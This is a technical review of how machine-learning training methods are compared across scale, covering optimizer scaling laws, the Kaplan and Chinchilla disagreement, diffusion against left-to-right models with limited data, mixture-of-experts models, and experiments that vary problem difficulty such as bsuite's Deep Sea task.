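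At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens as Muon with Hyperball (MuonH) to reach the same loss. It again needed only about 1.1 times as many as Muon with ordinary weight decay. The comparison covered one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, and MuonH's advantage grew with longer training. The team also used MuonH and AdamW to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower. They chose the settings for both of those runs by hand, so this result is weaker evidence than the one at 1.2 billion parameters.

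Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, MuonMD, which fixes the length of each matrix but adds learned multipliers for its rows and columns. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, they trained mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens. They fitted a curve to each optimizer's best runs and found exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and MuonMD, so the improvement was in the coefficient. At a loss of 2.635, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW (interval 1.49 to 1.63) and MuonMD needed 2.01 times less (1.94 to 2.11). With an exponent of 0.05, the twofold saving corresponds to a loss only about 3.5% lower.

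Those intervals are narrow partly because they come from refitting the curves to random resamples of the same runs, which does not capture errors in tuning. The team tuned one learning rate for each optimizer on the smallest model and set the rest with scaling rules. For AdamW and Muon, they used published rules without verifying them in this setting. For MuonMD, they used a gentler rule for longer runs after briefly checking that it worked better. They also set the floor to zero because their range of compute was too narrow to estimate it.

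In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result for Muon. On models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the gains of Muon and AdEMAMix over AdamW shrank with scale. The gain of their own optimizer, ADANA, grew to about 1.4. AdamW averages gradients over a fixed number of recent steps, while ADANA averages over a number that grows during training. Larger models train for more steps, so averaging over more steps has more opportunity to help.

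Part of ADANA's gain comes from a new weight-decay schedule that also helps AdamW. When AdamW used the same schedule, ADANA's gain at the largest sizes was a little over 1.3. Whether the gain grew with scale depended on a setting that controls how strongly ADANA dampens the influence of old gradients. The gain grew at a value of 0.85 but shrank at 0.75, so testing only 0.75 would have suggested that ADANA's advantage fades with scale.

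### Do these results conflict?

| Study | Parameters used per token | Tokens per parameter | Source of settings for larger models | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | formulas fitted to smaller models | Muon: 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 20 | smallest model, scaled by theory | Muon: steady at about 1.4 |
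| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | baseline set-up from the 2025 study | Muon: about 1.1; MuonH: 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Hägele and colleagues, 2026 | 270 to 810 million | about 55 | smallest model, scaled by rules | Muon: 1.55; MuonMD: 2.01; both steady |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 | 45 million to 2.6 billion | 20 | learning rates predicted from models of up to 664 million | Muon: shrinking; ADANA: rising to 1.4 |

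The results conflict only for ordinary Muon, whose gain shrinks in the first and last rows but stays steady in the work of Qiu and of Hägele. MuonH and MuonMD are different methods, so their lasting gains don't contradict a decline in Muon's.

Qiu and colleagues used the same model widths and depths as the 2025 study, so model size cannot explain the difference in results. They suspect the learning rate and weight decay settings. When they kept both constant as the models grew, Muon's advantage quickly disappeared. When they reduced both in proportion to width, a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's gain fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

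Their explanation is that the software multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate. AdamW's best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, so its effective decay falls automatically. The best learning rate for Muon's main weight matrices stays about the same, so the decay becomes too strong unless someone lowers it separately. The sequel also attributes the decline to ordinary weight decay. This explanation is probably incomplete, though, because the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning at each scale in the 2025 study.

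The data ratio is a less likely cause. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) varied the length of training and found that Muon's gain in tokens stayed between about 1.4 and 1.7 across most of the range. Using the same ratio for both methods can still slightly favour one of them. Qiu and colleagues estimated the best ratio as 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so training both at 20 puts Muon further from its optimum.

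Qiu and colleagues used about 130,000 tokens per batch, and the 2025 study used at least 400,000. Larger batches generally favour matrix-based optimizers, so based on batch size alone, the 2025 study should have found the larger gain, but it found the smaller one. Ferbach and colleagues mostly used batches of about 66,000 tokens and say they did not investigate Muon deeply. Their result for Muon should therefore carry less weight than their result for ADANA.

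The disagreement is also small when expressed as a difference in exponents. From 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, compute grows about 85-fold if the ratio of data to parameters stays constant. If AdamW's exponent is 0.05, a gain that falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range implies that Muon's is about 0.003 lower. The best current reading is that Muon's gain can remain near 1.4 up to about a billion parameters with suitable settings. The experiments are too small to show whether it stays there in larger models. Developers have used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, but those runs don't measure the gain without AdamW runs of the same size for comparison.

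### A theory that predicts a better exponent

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that optimizers like Muon should improve the scaling exponent itself. They studied random-feature regression, a simplified model in which the first layer of a network stays random and only the final layer learns. The inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others, as language data seem to.

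Ordinary gradient descent learns high-variance directions quickly and low-variance directions very slowly. A larger model can represent more of the low-variance directions, but gradient descent makes little use of them. Preconditioned optimizers rescale the gradient so that all directions progress at more similar speeds. Loss should therefore fall faster with model size under these optimizers than under gradient descent, and the benefit should be greatest when the variances are very unequal.

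The simulations mostly followed this pattern. With variances meant to resemble those of language, the exponent of loss against model size was 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for the stand-in for AdamW, and 0.31 for both the stand-in for Muon and the strongest preconditioner. The difference relevant to the dispute, between the stand-ins for Muon and AdamW, was therefore about 0.15. With much more equal variances, the gap between gradient descent and the strongest preconditioner fell from about 0.20 to 0.055.

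The argument behind these numbers is heuristic. In the simulation, gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps at every model size, while the strongest preconditioner solved the problem directly. With enough examples and steps, gradient descent on such a regression should reach almost the same solution, so the difference in exponents depends on stopping it early. Real training also stops early, but the number of steps varies with model size.

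Ramani and Jain acknowledge that their theory does not explain why Muon's gain shrank in the 2025 study, and they leave open whether the effect transfers to large language models. Hägele and colleagues found almost no gap in exponents, and a gap near 0.15 would have been obvious in their experiments, although their exponents measure loss against compute. Ramani and Jain propose testing their theory directly by training transformers on ordinary text and on a version with more equal variances. If they are right, Muon's advantage should shrink or vanish on the second version.

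### Why fitted exponents are unreliable

Even good data may not settle whether two exponents differ. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They first fitted a separate formula for each optimizer, with one term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of tokens D:

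L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The fitted exponents for model size and data were 0.49 and 0.38 for AdamW, and 0.40 and 0.27 for Muon. Taken alone, these exponents would mean that AdamW improves faster with scale, although Muon made better use of the data in the same experiments. The fits also gave Muon a lower floor, 1.90 against 2.11, which offsets its smaller exponents.

Over a narrow range of model sizes, a larger A with a larger α gives almost the same values of A/N^α as a smaller A with a smaller α, so different combinations of numbers produce nearly the same curve. When Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time and refitted AdamW's curve, A averaged 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, but the predicted losses barely changed.

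They therefore fitted A, B, E and both exponents to AdamW alone and gave every other optimizer only two multipliers, one for the effective model size and one for the effective amount of data. Muon's multiplier for model size was close to 1. Its multiplier for data was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another with a different architecture and dataset, so an optimizer's gain depends partly on the model and data used to measure it.

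The team fitted both kinds of formula to models with fewer than a billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared formula had less than half the squared error of the separate ones. On the runs used for fitting, however, its error was at least three times that of the separate formulas, which suggests that the shared exponents are a useful simplification but not exactly right. The shared formula also cannot be used to test whether optimizers have different exponents, because it assumes that they do not. In the team's own analysis of an idealised problem, accelerated gradient descent has a larger exponent than ordinary gradient descent.

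### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws is over how developers should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated this split in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got a different result in 2022, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it. Both groups studied transformers that predict the next token, and neither introduced a new learning algorithm.

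*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 in the earlier Kaplan work and as C^0.50 in the later Chinchilla work. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model under Kaplan's law is 155 times as large and is trained on 6.5 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and data both increase about 32 times.

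Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference to Kaplan's group leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings represent individual tokens and make up a much larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at Kaplan's smaller scale and left out the embeddings, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by Tomer Porian and colleagues, shows how much Kaplan's parameter count distorts a ladder of model sizes. The count is 93.5% too low for the smallest model, which has about 5 million parameters, and 8.4% too low for the largest, which has about 900 million. From the smallest model to the largest, the true number of parameters grows 174-fold, while Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold.

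Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law and then made three corrections that brought it into close agreement with the Chinchilla law. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, shortened a warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) that had been too long for small models, and tuned the optimizer separately for different sizes. Two of the three corrections concern training settings, so they give tuning a larger role than Pearce and Song do. Both explanations show that an apparent difference in scaling can come entirely from the experimenters' choices.

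In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann's group used three methods to estimate the best model size, and the third fitted the formula with separate terms for parameters and data. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted that formula. They found that the published values fit the data poorly and that the reported confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group had probably done fewer than 500. The refit changed the exponent for the best model size from 0.46 to about 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

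### Comparing training methods and datasets together

Repeating experiments at several model sizes can also show whether a ranking depends on the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues compared two ways of training models on images and their captions. CLIP learns to match each image with the right caption, while MaMMUT also learns to write captions. The team fitted scaling laws for both methods on three open datasets, DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN, and checked the predictions against runs left out of the fit.

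MaMMUT improved more with scale on all three datasets and on several kinds of task, including classification and image retrieval, so the result is less likely to depend on one dataset or one test. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that comparing whole scaling curves protects better against misleading conclusions than comparing a few selected points, especially when those points are all at small scale. Other researchers can repeat such a comparison only if the data, training code and evaluations are all open, and open datasets of this size are still scarce.

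## Experiments that change which resource is scarce

Experiments that train a series of increasingly large models usually give each larger model more fresh text, which developers may not be able to do for much longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3% while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. A team short of text may need a different method from a team short of chips. Researchers can check this by fixing one resource, varying another and seeing whether the ranking of methods changes.

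### Diffusion against left-to-right language models

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks in text, whereas most language models predict each token from the ones before it. For each training passage, the software picks a masking rate between 0 and 100%, hides roughly that share of the tokens at random, and has the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over many steps.

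Earlier studies had found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. Those studies used each token only once, so data and compute grew together, and nobody could tell whether diffusion models were short of data or compute. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated the two by fixing the data at 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens and varying the model size and the number of passes through the data, up to 800. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models, with the same basic transformer and training settings.

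With 100 million unique tokens, which model had the lower loss depended on compute. After one pass, at the model size that earlier scaling laws recommend, the left-to-right model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The best left-to-right model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and left-to-right models overfitted with more passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no overfitting. It used 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 29 times as many as the best left-to-right model.

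Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted scaling laws to both kinds of model and calculated the compute C at which they tie, given U unique tokens:

C ≈ 192·U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the crossover compute is 4.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 16,000 times the compute-optimal amount for a single pass. Doubling the data multiplies the crossover compute by 4.5. With a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives a crossover of 2.3 × 10^28 FLOPs, thousands of times more than Microsoft AI used for the main training phase of its 2026 model. This extrapolates to 10,000 times more data than the experiments used, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage is confined to small datasets.

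The team also estimated how quickly repeated text loses its value. In the formula they used, U unique tokens read E times are worth as much as

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

fresh tokens, where R sets how many repeats help before the benefit fades. The fitted R was about 31 for left-to-right models and about 500 for diffusion models. After 100 passes, a dataset is therefore worth about 31 times its size in fresh text to a left-to-right model and about 91 times to a diffusion model. However, D′ never falls as E grows, so the formula cannot describe overfitting. It accounted for 98% of the variation in the diffusion models' losses but only 76% for the left-to-right models.

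Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar reversal with larger models, judging them mainly by benchmark accuracy. They fixed the model at 1 billion parameters and the training at 96 billion tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion overtook left-to-right training during the run. This happened later as the number of unique tokens rose, and above about 1.5 billion it did not happen before the run ended. Diffusion also overtook earlier when the models were larger and later when the text was better.

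Diffusion's advantage requires much more compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as many training FLOPs as left-to-right models to reach their best performance. If a diffusion model takes one step per token, generating text takes from 16 times as many FLOPs (for 16 tokens) to 4,700 times as many (for 4,096 tokens). This is because it processes the whole passage again at every step, while a left-to-right model reuses stored results for earlier tokens. Much of the diffusion model's work can run in parallel, so the difference in waiting time is smaller than the difference in FLOPs.

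### Why diffusion models might learn more from repeated text

A left-to-right model gets the same prediction problems each time it rereads a passage, whereas a diffusion model gets new ones because there are 2^L ways to mask a passage of L tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether other kinds of variety would also help left-to-right models. Neither hiding random input tokens nor randomly dropping some of the connections between tokens improved the loss.

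Prabhudesai and colleagues then trained left-to-right models on text in several orders, made by adding random shifts to the tokens' positions. The typical shift ranged from one place in the mildest reordering to 15 in the strongest. The loss fell as the number of orders increased, and with 16 orders it came close to that of diffusion models. They concluded that diffusion models benefit from being trained to predict tokens in many orders.

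Random noise helped more in other experiments. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input tokens clearly helped a left-to-right model, though not enough to match diffusion. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a left-to-right model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its lowest loss was 4.015 with ordinary training, 3.910 when they hid 15% of the tokens and 3.841 when they replaced 15% with random ones. Training on half the passages backwards also gave 3.910, and the best combination of methods gave 3.805.

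### The comparison with stronger weight decay

All three studies used a weight decay of 0.1 or less, which is usual when a model is trained on each token about once. Kim and colleagues had found that left-to-right models trained on repeated text need far more, up to about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. The diffusion models may therefore have been compared with badly tuned left-to-right models.

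*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens, with weight decay as the main change. The strong weight decay setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two.

| Validation loss | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
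| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Left-to-right, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion models did better at every size. With strong weight decay, the left-to-right models had slightly lower losses, although they trained for only 16 or 32 passes through the data, compared with 500 or 800 for the diffusion models. An earlier paper, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), attributed most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly dropping tokens and reported that left-to-right models with dropout and weight decay did as well or better.

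The last two rows of the table do not prove that left-to-right models are better, because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for the left-to-right models, but copied the resulting weight decay to the diffusion models. The left-to-right lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grew, so it might disappear at the sizes Ni and colleagues tested. Most of the published gap probably came from too little weight decay, and it is still unclear which kind of model is better when data is scarce.

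Masking seems to have some value of its own. In addition to their usual training, Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models to predict the next token from a partly masked copy of each passage. This lowered the loss at every model size, even with strong weight decay, and by about 0.03 for the two largest models. They estimate that the added task helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. It adds compute during training but none when the model generates text, so a developer may be able to get part of diffusion's benefit without the large amount of compute that diffusion needs for generation.

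### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues discovered the need for strong weight decay by asking how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and as much compute as anyone wanted. With customary settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size, the loss fell steadily as the number of parameters N grew (in billions):

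L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

If compute is unlimited, comparing two methods at a particular budget makes little sense, because either could use more. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the limits of the fitted curves. Here the limit is 3.43, the loss an infinitely large model would reach.

As another way to use unlimited compute, the team trained several models on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. One theory is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different models learn different ones.

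| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Customary weight decay, best single model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, limit for larger models | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, limit for more members | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble with retuned members, limit | 3.27 |
| Limit for both larger members and more of them | 3.17 |

A large ensemble did best when its members were trained with more passes and less weight decay than was best for a single model. These settings made each member overfit more, but averaging seems to have cancelled much of the damage. Using the best single-model settings for every member would have limited the ensemble to 3.34 instead of 3.27. Member size mattered too, since even an unlimited number of models with 150 million parameters would not match the limit for a single large model.

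Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on fitting curves to the limits of other curves, so it is less certain than the measured results. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. If each model made 16 passes through the data, as their rule for ensembles implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs. That is about 11,000 times the compute-optimal amount for one pass through 200 million tokens, so a team short of chips would reject the ensemble recipe.

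However, the finished model can take little compute to run. The team generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models with equal resources

Researchers usually compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones at equal training compute, and the mixture-of-experts models tend to perform better. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) found that they matched dense models with about a quarter of the compute at modest budgets, though the gap narrowed at larger ones. But the largest mixture-of-experts model in the paper had 1.1 trillion parameters, while the dense model with equal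 compute had 6.7 billion, so the comparison is of little use to someone with limited memory.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) also compares mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total number of parameters. This should favour the dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The team trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, varying the share of parameters used for each token.

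With 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, the mixture-of-experts models outperformed the dense model when each token used between about 15% and 48% of the parameters, and the dense model did better outside that range. The best share of parameters to use per token was about 20%, at both 2 and 7 billion parameters. The gain there was 0.0064 bits per character. The dense model improved by 0.0113 bits per character when given 1.8 times as much compute, so interpolating between the two dense results gives a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.4.

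The models in that comparison still trained on different amounts of data. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters per token does less computation per token, so it needs 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model to use the same total compute. Li and colleagues therefore ran further tests at 3 and 7 billion parameters, training the mixture-of-experts models repeatedly on the dense model's data until they had used equal compute. Repeating the data raised their loss only slightly, and in the favourable range they still beat the dense models.

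The benchmark results were less favourable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 32.9% when trained on fresh data and 24.6%, about chance, when trained on repeated data. A dense model scored 31.3% but used nearly twice the compute. The claim that the mixture-of-experts model wins when all three resources are equal therefore rests mainly on loss. The team did not equalise a fourth resource, time, and mixture-of-experts models generally achieve lower hardware utilisation. With a gain of 1.4, the model would lose its advantage in training time if its utilisation fell below about 70% of the dense model's.

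### Continual learning with limited compute

Continual learning is the study of systems that learn from a stream of new data without forgetting what they learned before. Researchers usually let a system store only a few old examples but put no limit on its training compute. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argued in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that compute is scarcer than storage in most real systems. They calculated that storing one large benchmark would cost about 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it would cost about $100.

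They therefore let every method keep all past data and limited the number of training updates instead. An image classifier received new pictures in 20 batches. After each batch, it could make 400 updates in tests on one image collection and 100 in tests on another, which consisted of landmarks. The baseline trained on a random sample of everything stored so far, with equal numbers from each class in most tests. Methods that did extra work got fewer updates. Those that used compute to choose informative examples, for instance, got half as many.

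In over 1,500 GPU-hours of experiments, no method consistently beat the baseline. One popular approach is distillation from an earlier version of the model. The better distillation methods averaged at most 26.4% accuracy on the landmark collection, compared with 35.7% for the baseline, but trailed by only about one percentage point on the other collection.

The one-point differences may partly reflect how the team adjusted for distillation's extra compute. Each update needs an extra forward pass, so the team cut the number of updates to two thirds. By the usual rule that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, cutting to three quarters would have kept total compute the same. The larger cut is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap on the landmarks.

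The gap also depended on the compute budget. Distillation finished 11.4 points behind the baseline with 40 updates per batch of landmarks, and 3.9 points behind with 400. The ranking did not reverse within this range, but the trend suggests that limited compute was the main problem. Prabhu and colleagues did not rerun the same methods with limited memory and free compute, so the contrast with earlier results comes from comparing different studies.

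### Exchanging compute for data in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program can exchange compute for data by making more updates for each new action. Value-based programs use these updates to train a network that predicts future rewards. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied this exchange with three algorithms on 12 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. For a fixed target performance, they found that the number of environment steps D depends on the number of updates per step σ as

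D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min is the experience the task requires however many updates the program makes, and β and α are fitted constants. The compute is about 10·N·B·σ·D, where N is the number of parameters and B the number of stored examples in each update. The factor is 10 instead of the 6 for language models because each update needs extra forward passes.

An invented task shows how the best choice depends on how environment steps are weighted against updates. Suppose the program needs 100,000 + 400,000/√σ steps and every update uses the same amount of resources. The last three columns give the total resource use, measured in updates, when one environment step counts as 1, 10 or 100 updates.

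| Updates per step | Steps needed | Updates needed | Total if a step costs 1 | Total if a step costs 10 | Total if a step costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 5.5 million | 50.5 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 4.2 million | 31.2 million |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million | 3.4 million | 5.2 million | 23.2 million |

One update per step is cheapest at the lowest price, four at the middle price and 16 at the highest. All three settings are on the Pareto frontier.

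Increasing σ is not enough to get this exchange in real programs. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best learning rate and batch size both fall as σ rises, because frequent updates on the same experience encourage overfitting and can leave the network less able to learn. Settings tuned at two updates per step gave worse results when reused at other values of σ. With adjusted settings, curves fitted to part of the range predicted the data and compute needed outside it. However, the models were fairly small, and their size stayed fixed within the analysis. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) examines the choice between a larger network and more updates. More updates take longer because they must run one after another, but they need little extra memory.

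### Choosing which resource to fix

The simplest rule is to hold fixed whatever will be scarce when someone uses the method. A hospital with limited patient records and access to rented chips should give every method the same records and let each one train until it stops improving. BabyLM, a contest for language models, similarly limits training text. A company with more text than it can process should fix compute and give every method fresh data.

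If data and compute both cost money, a researcher can combine them into one budget. Rybkin and colleagues use C + δ·D, where δ is the price of a unit of data in units of compute. As the invented task shows, the ranking then depends on δ, which will differ between users.

A researcher who does not know users' prices for data and compute can instead report each method's frontier over the two, and readers can apply their own prices. This takes many more training runs than a comparison at one budget. Every point also needs its own tuning because, as Xu and colleagues' results show, the amount of weight decay that suits one pass through the data can make a method look far worse after 50 passes.

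A frontier over training data and training compute leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A company that expects to generate long texts for many users may need to limit inference compute first, which could rule out a diffusion model despite its data efficiency.

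## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the problem

The ranking of two methods can depend on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the budget. The average score on a fixed test set of easy and hard questions hides this. One method may score 60% by solving every easy question and no hard ones, while another may score 60% by solving that share of the questions at each level. On a harder test, these two methods would get very different scores.

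Test sets differ in more than difficulty, so adding a harder one does not isolate the effect of difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that write out long reasoning before they answer with versions that answer directly, giving both the same number of tokens. Both did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning versions were ahead on a 2024 contest and further ahead on the 2025 contest. Long reasoning may help more with harder problems, or the models may have seen more of the older questions during training. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which counts against the idea that it was harder, but the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

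Researchers can avoid this problem by using a family of tasks whose difficulty they can adjust, such as puzzles of different sizes. They test each method at every combination of difficulty and budget. For example, a hypothetical method A might need about 2^n trials to solve a problem of size n, while method B needs about 10·n³. If each trial has the same small chance of success, a method that needs K trials on average succeeds within T trials with probability of about 1 − e^(−T/K).

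| Problem size | 100 trials (A / B) | 10,000 trials (A / B) | 1,000,000 trials (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% / 8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 9% / 1% | 100% / 63% | 100% / 100% |
| 15 | 0% / 0% | 26% / 26% | 100% / 100% |
| 20 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 12% | 61% / 100% |
| 30 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% | 0% / 98% |

With 10,000 trials, A does better at size 10 and B does better at size 20. Many other combinations of size and trial count show no difference between the methods. With a million trials, both solve everything up to size 15 (a ceiling effect), and with 100 trials, both fail at size 15 and above (a floor effect).

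A ceiling can also make the algorithm that scales worse appear to scale better. When the problem grows from size 5 to size 10, the number of trials A needs rises 32-fold, while the number B needs rises only eightfold. Yet with a budget of 10,000 trials, B falls to 63% and A stays at 100%, because A needed so few trials at size 5 that even 32 times as many fit within the budget.

### Controlled experiments instead of races

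The argument for this kind of design is older than modern neural networks. In *Testing Heuristics*, J. N. Hooker (1995) objected that researchers tested algorithms as if they were running races. A race shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each algorithm combines many ideas and any of them could explain the win. Standard test problems also put new methods with different strengths at a disadvantage. Researchers mostly publish an algorithm when it does well on the problems in their paper, so the problems that accumulate tend to suit existing algorithms.

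Hooker recommended factorial experiments. The researcher lists factors that might affect performance, such as problem size, chooses several levels for each, and generates a set of problems for every combination of levels. The results show how each factor affects performance when the others stay constant, and whether its effect depends on the others. The problems need not be realistic, since their purpose is to isolate causes.

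Choosing which factors to vary is hard. One of Hooker's examples is satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every formula in a set is true. Randomly generated problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value. But practical problems with the same ratio vary greatly in difficulty, because they have structures that rarely arise at random. An experiment that varied only the ratio would miss the effect of these structures.

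Hooker also hoped to end disputes about fair tuning by treating an algorithm's settings as further factors in the experiment. For neural networks, this quickly takes a lot of computation. Five levels of difficulty, four budgets, five learning rates and three repeats require 300 training runs for each method. Hooker had in mind algorithms that one person could test overnight on a workstation. Most experiments of this kind on learning algorithms still use small, artificial tasks.

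### Exploration on a growing grid

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of such tasks, known as bsuite. Its designers varied the difficulty of 13 environments to make 468 tasks, according to *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023). Each environment isolates one ability, and the designers were more interested in how performance changes with difficulty than in the final score.

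The Deep Sea task tests exploration. A program starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. A step to the right has a penalty of 0.01/N, and a step to the left has none. A program that goes right at every step gets a reward of 1, or 0.99 after the penalties. The action that moves the program right differs from square to square, so the program cannot succeed by repeating one action.

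A program that moves at random goes right N times in a row with probability 2^(−N), so on average it needs about 1,000 episodes to find the reward when N is 10, a million when N is 20 and 10^15 when N is 50. A program that learns from the small penalties takes even longer, because it learns to go left to avoid them.

Directed exploration needs far fewer episodes. The program can reach only N(N+1)/2 squares, with two actions in each, so there are N(N+1) actions to try. If it records which actions it has tried and heads for an untried one in every episode, it learns the result of at least one new action each time and finds the reward within N(N+1) episodes, or 2,550 when N is 50. A neural network has no such exact record, so this figure only illustrates why the number of episodes can be polynomial in N instead of exponential.

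Osband and colleagues ran three programs for 10,000 episodes on grids from 10 to 50 squares wide. DQN and A2C, two standard methods, failed on the larger grids, but Bootstrapped DQN continued to learn as the grid grew. It trains several networks and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it explores possibilities on which the networks disagree. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) similarly found that two methods that account for uncertainty scaled to large grids, while soft Q-learning did not.

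Poor tuning does not seem to explain DQN's failure. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) searched for better settings with three tuning programs, and none found settings that let DQN solve the larger grids.

An algorithm that scales well with grid size may still scale poorly with other kinds of difficulty. In a variant of Deep Sea, steps to the right sometimes fail and the rewards are noisy. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) reports that Bootstrapped DQN did much worse on this variant, while the paper's own method did well on both versions.

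The ranking also changes when the task requires memory. In another bsuite task, the program sees one bit of information and has to use it N steps later. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing when N was above 1. A2C, which had a recurrent network, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that, because its training procedure passed errors back through only 30 steps. A test at a single length would not have revealed this limit.

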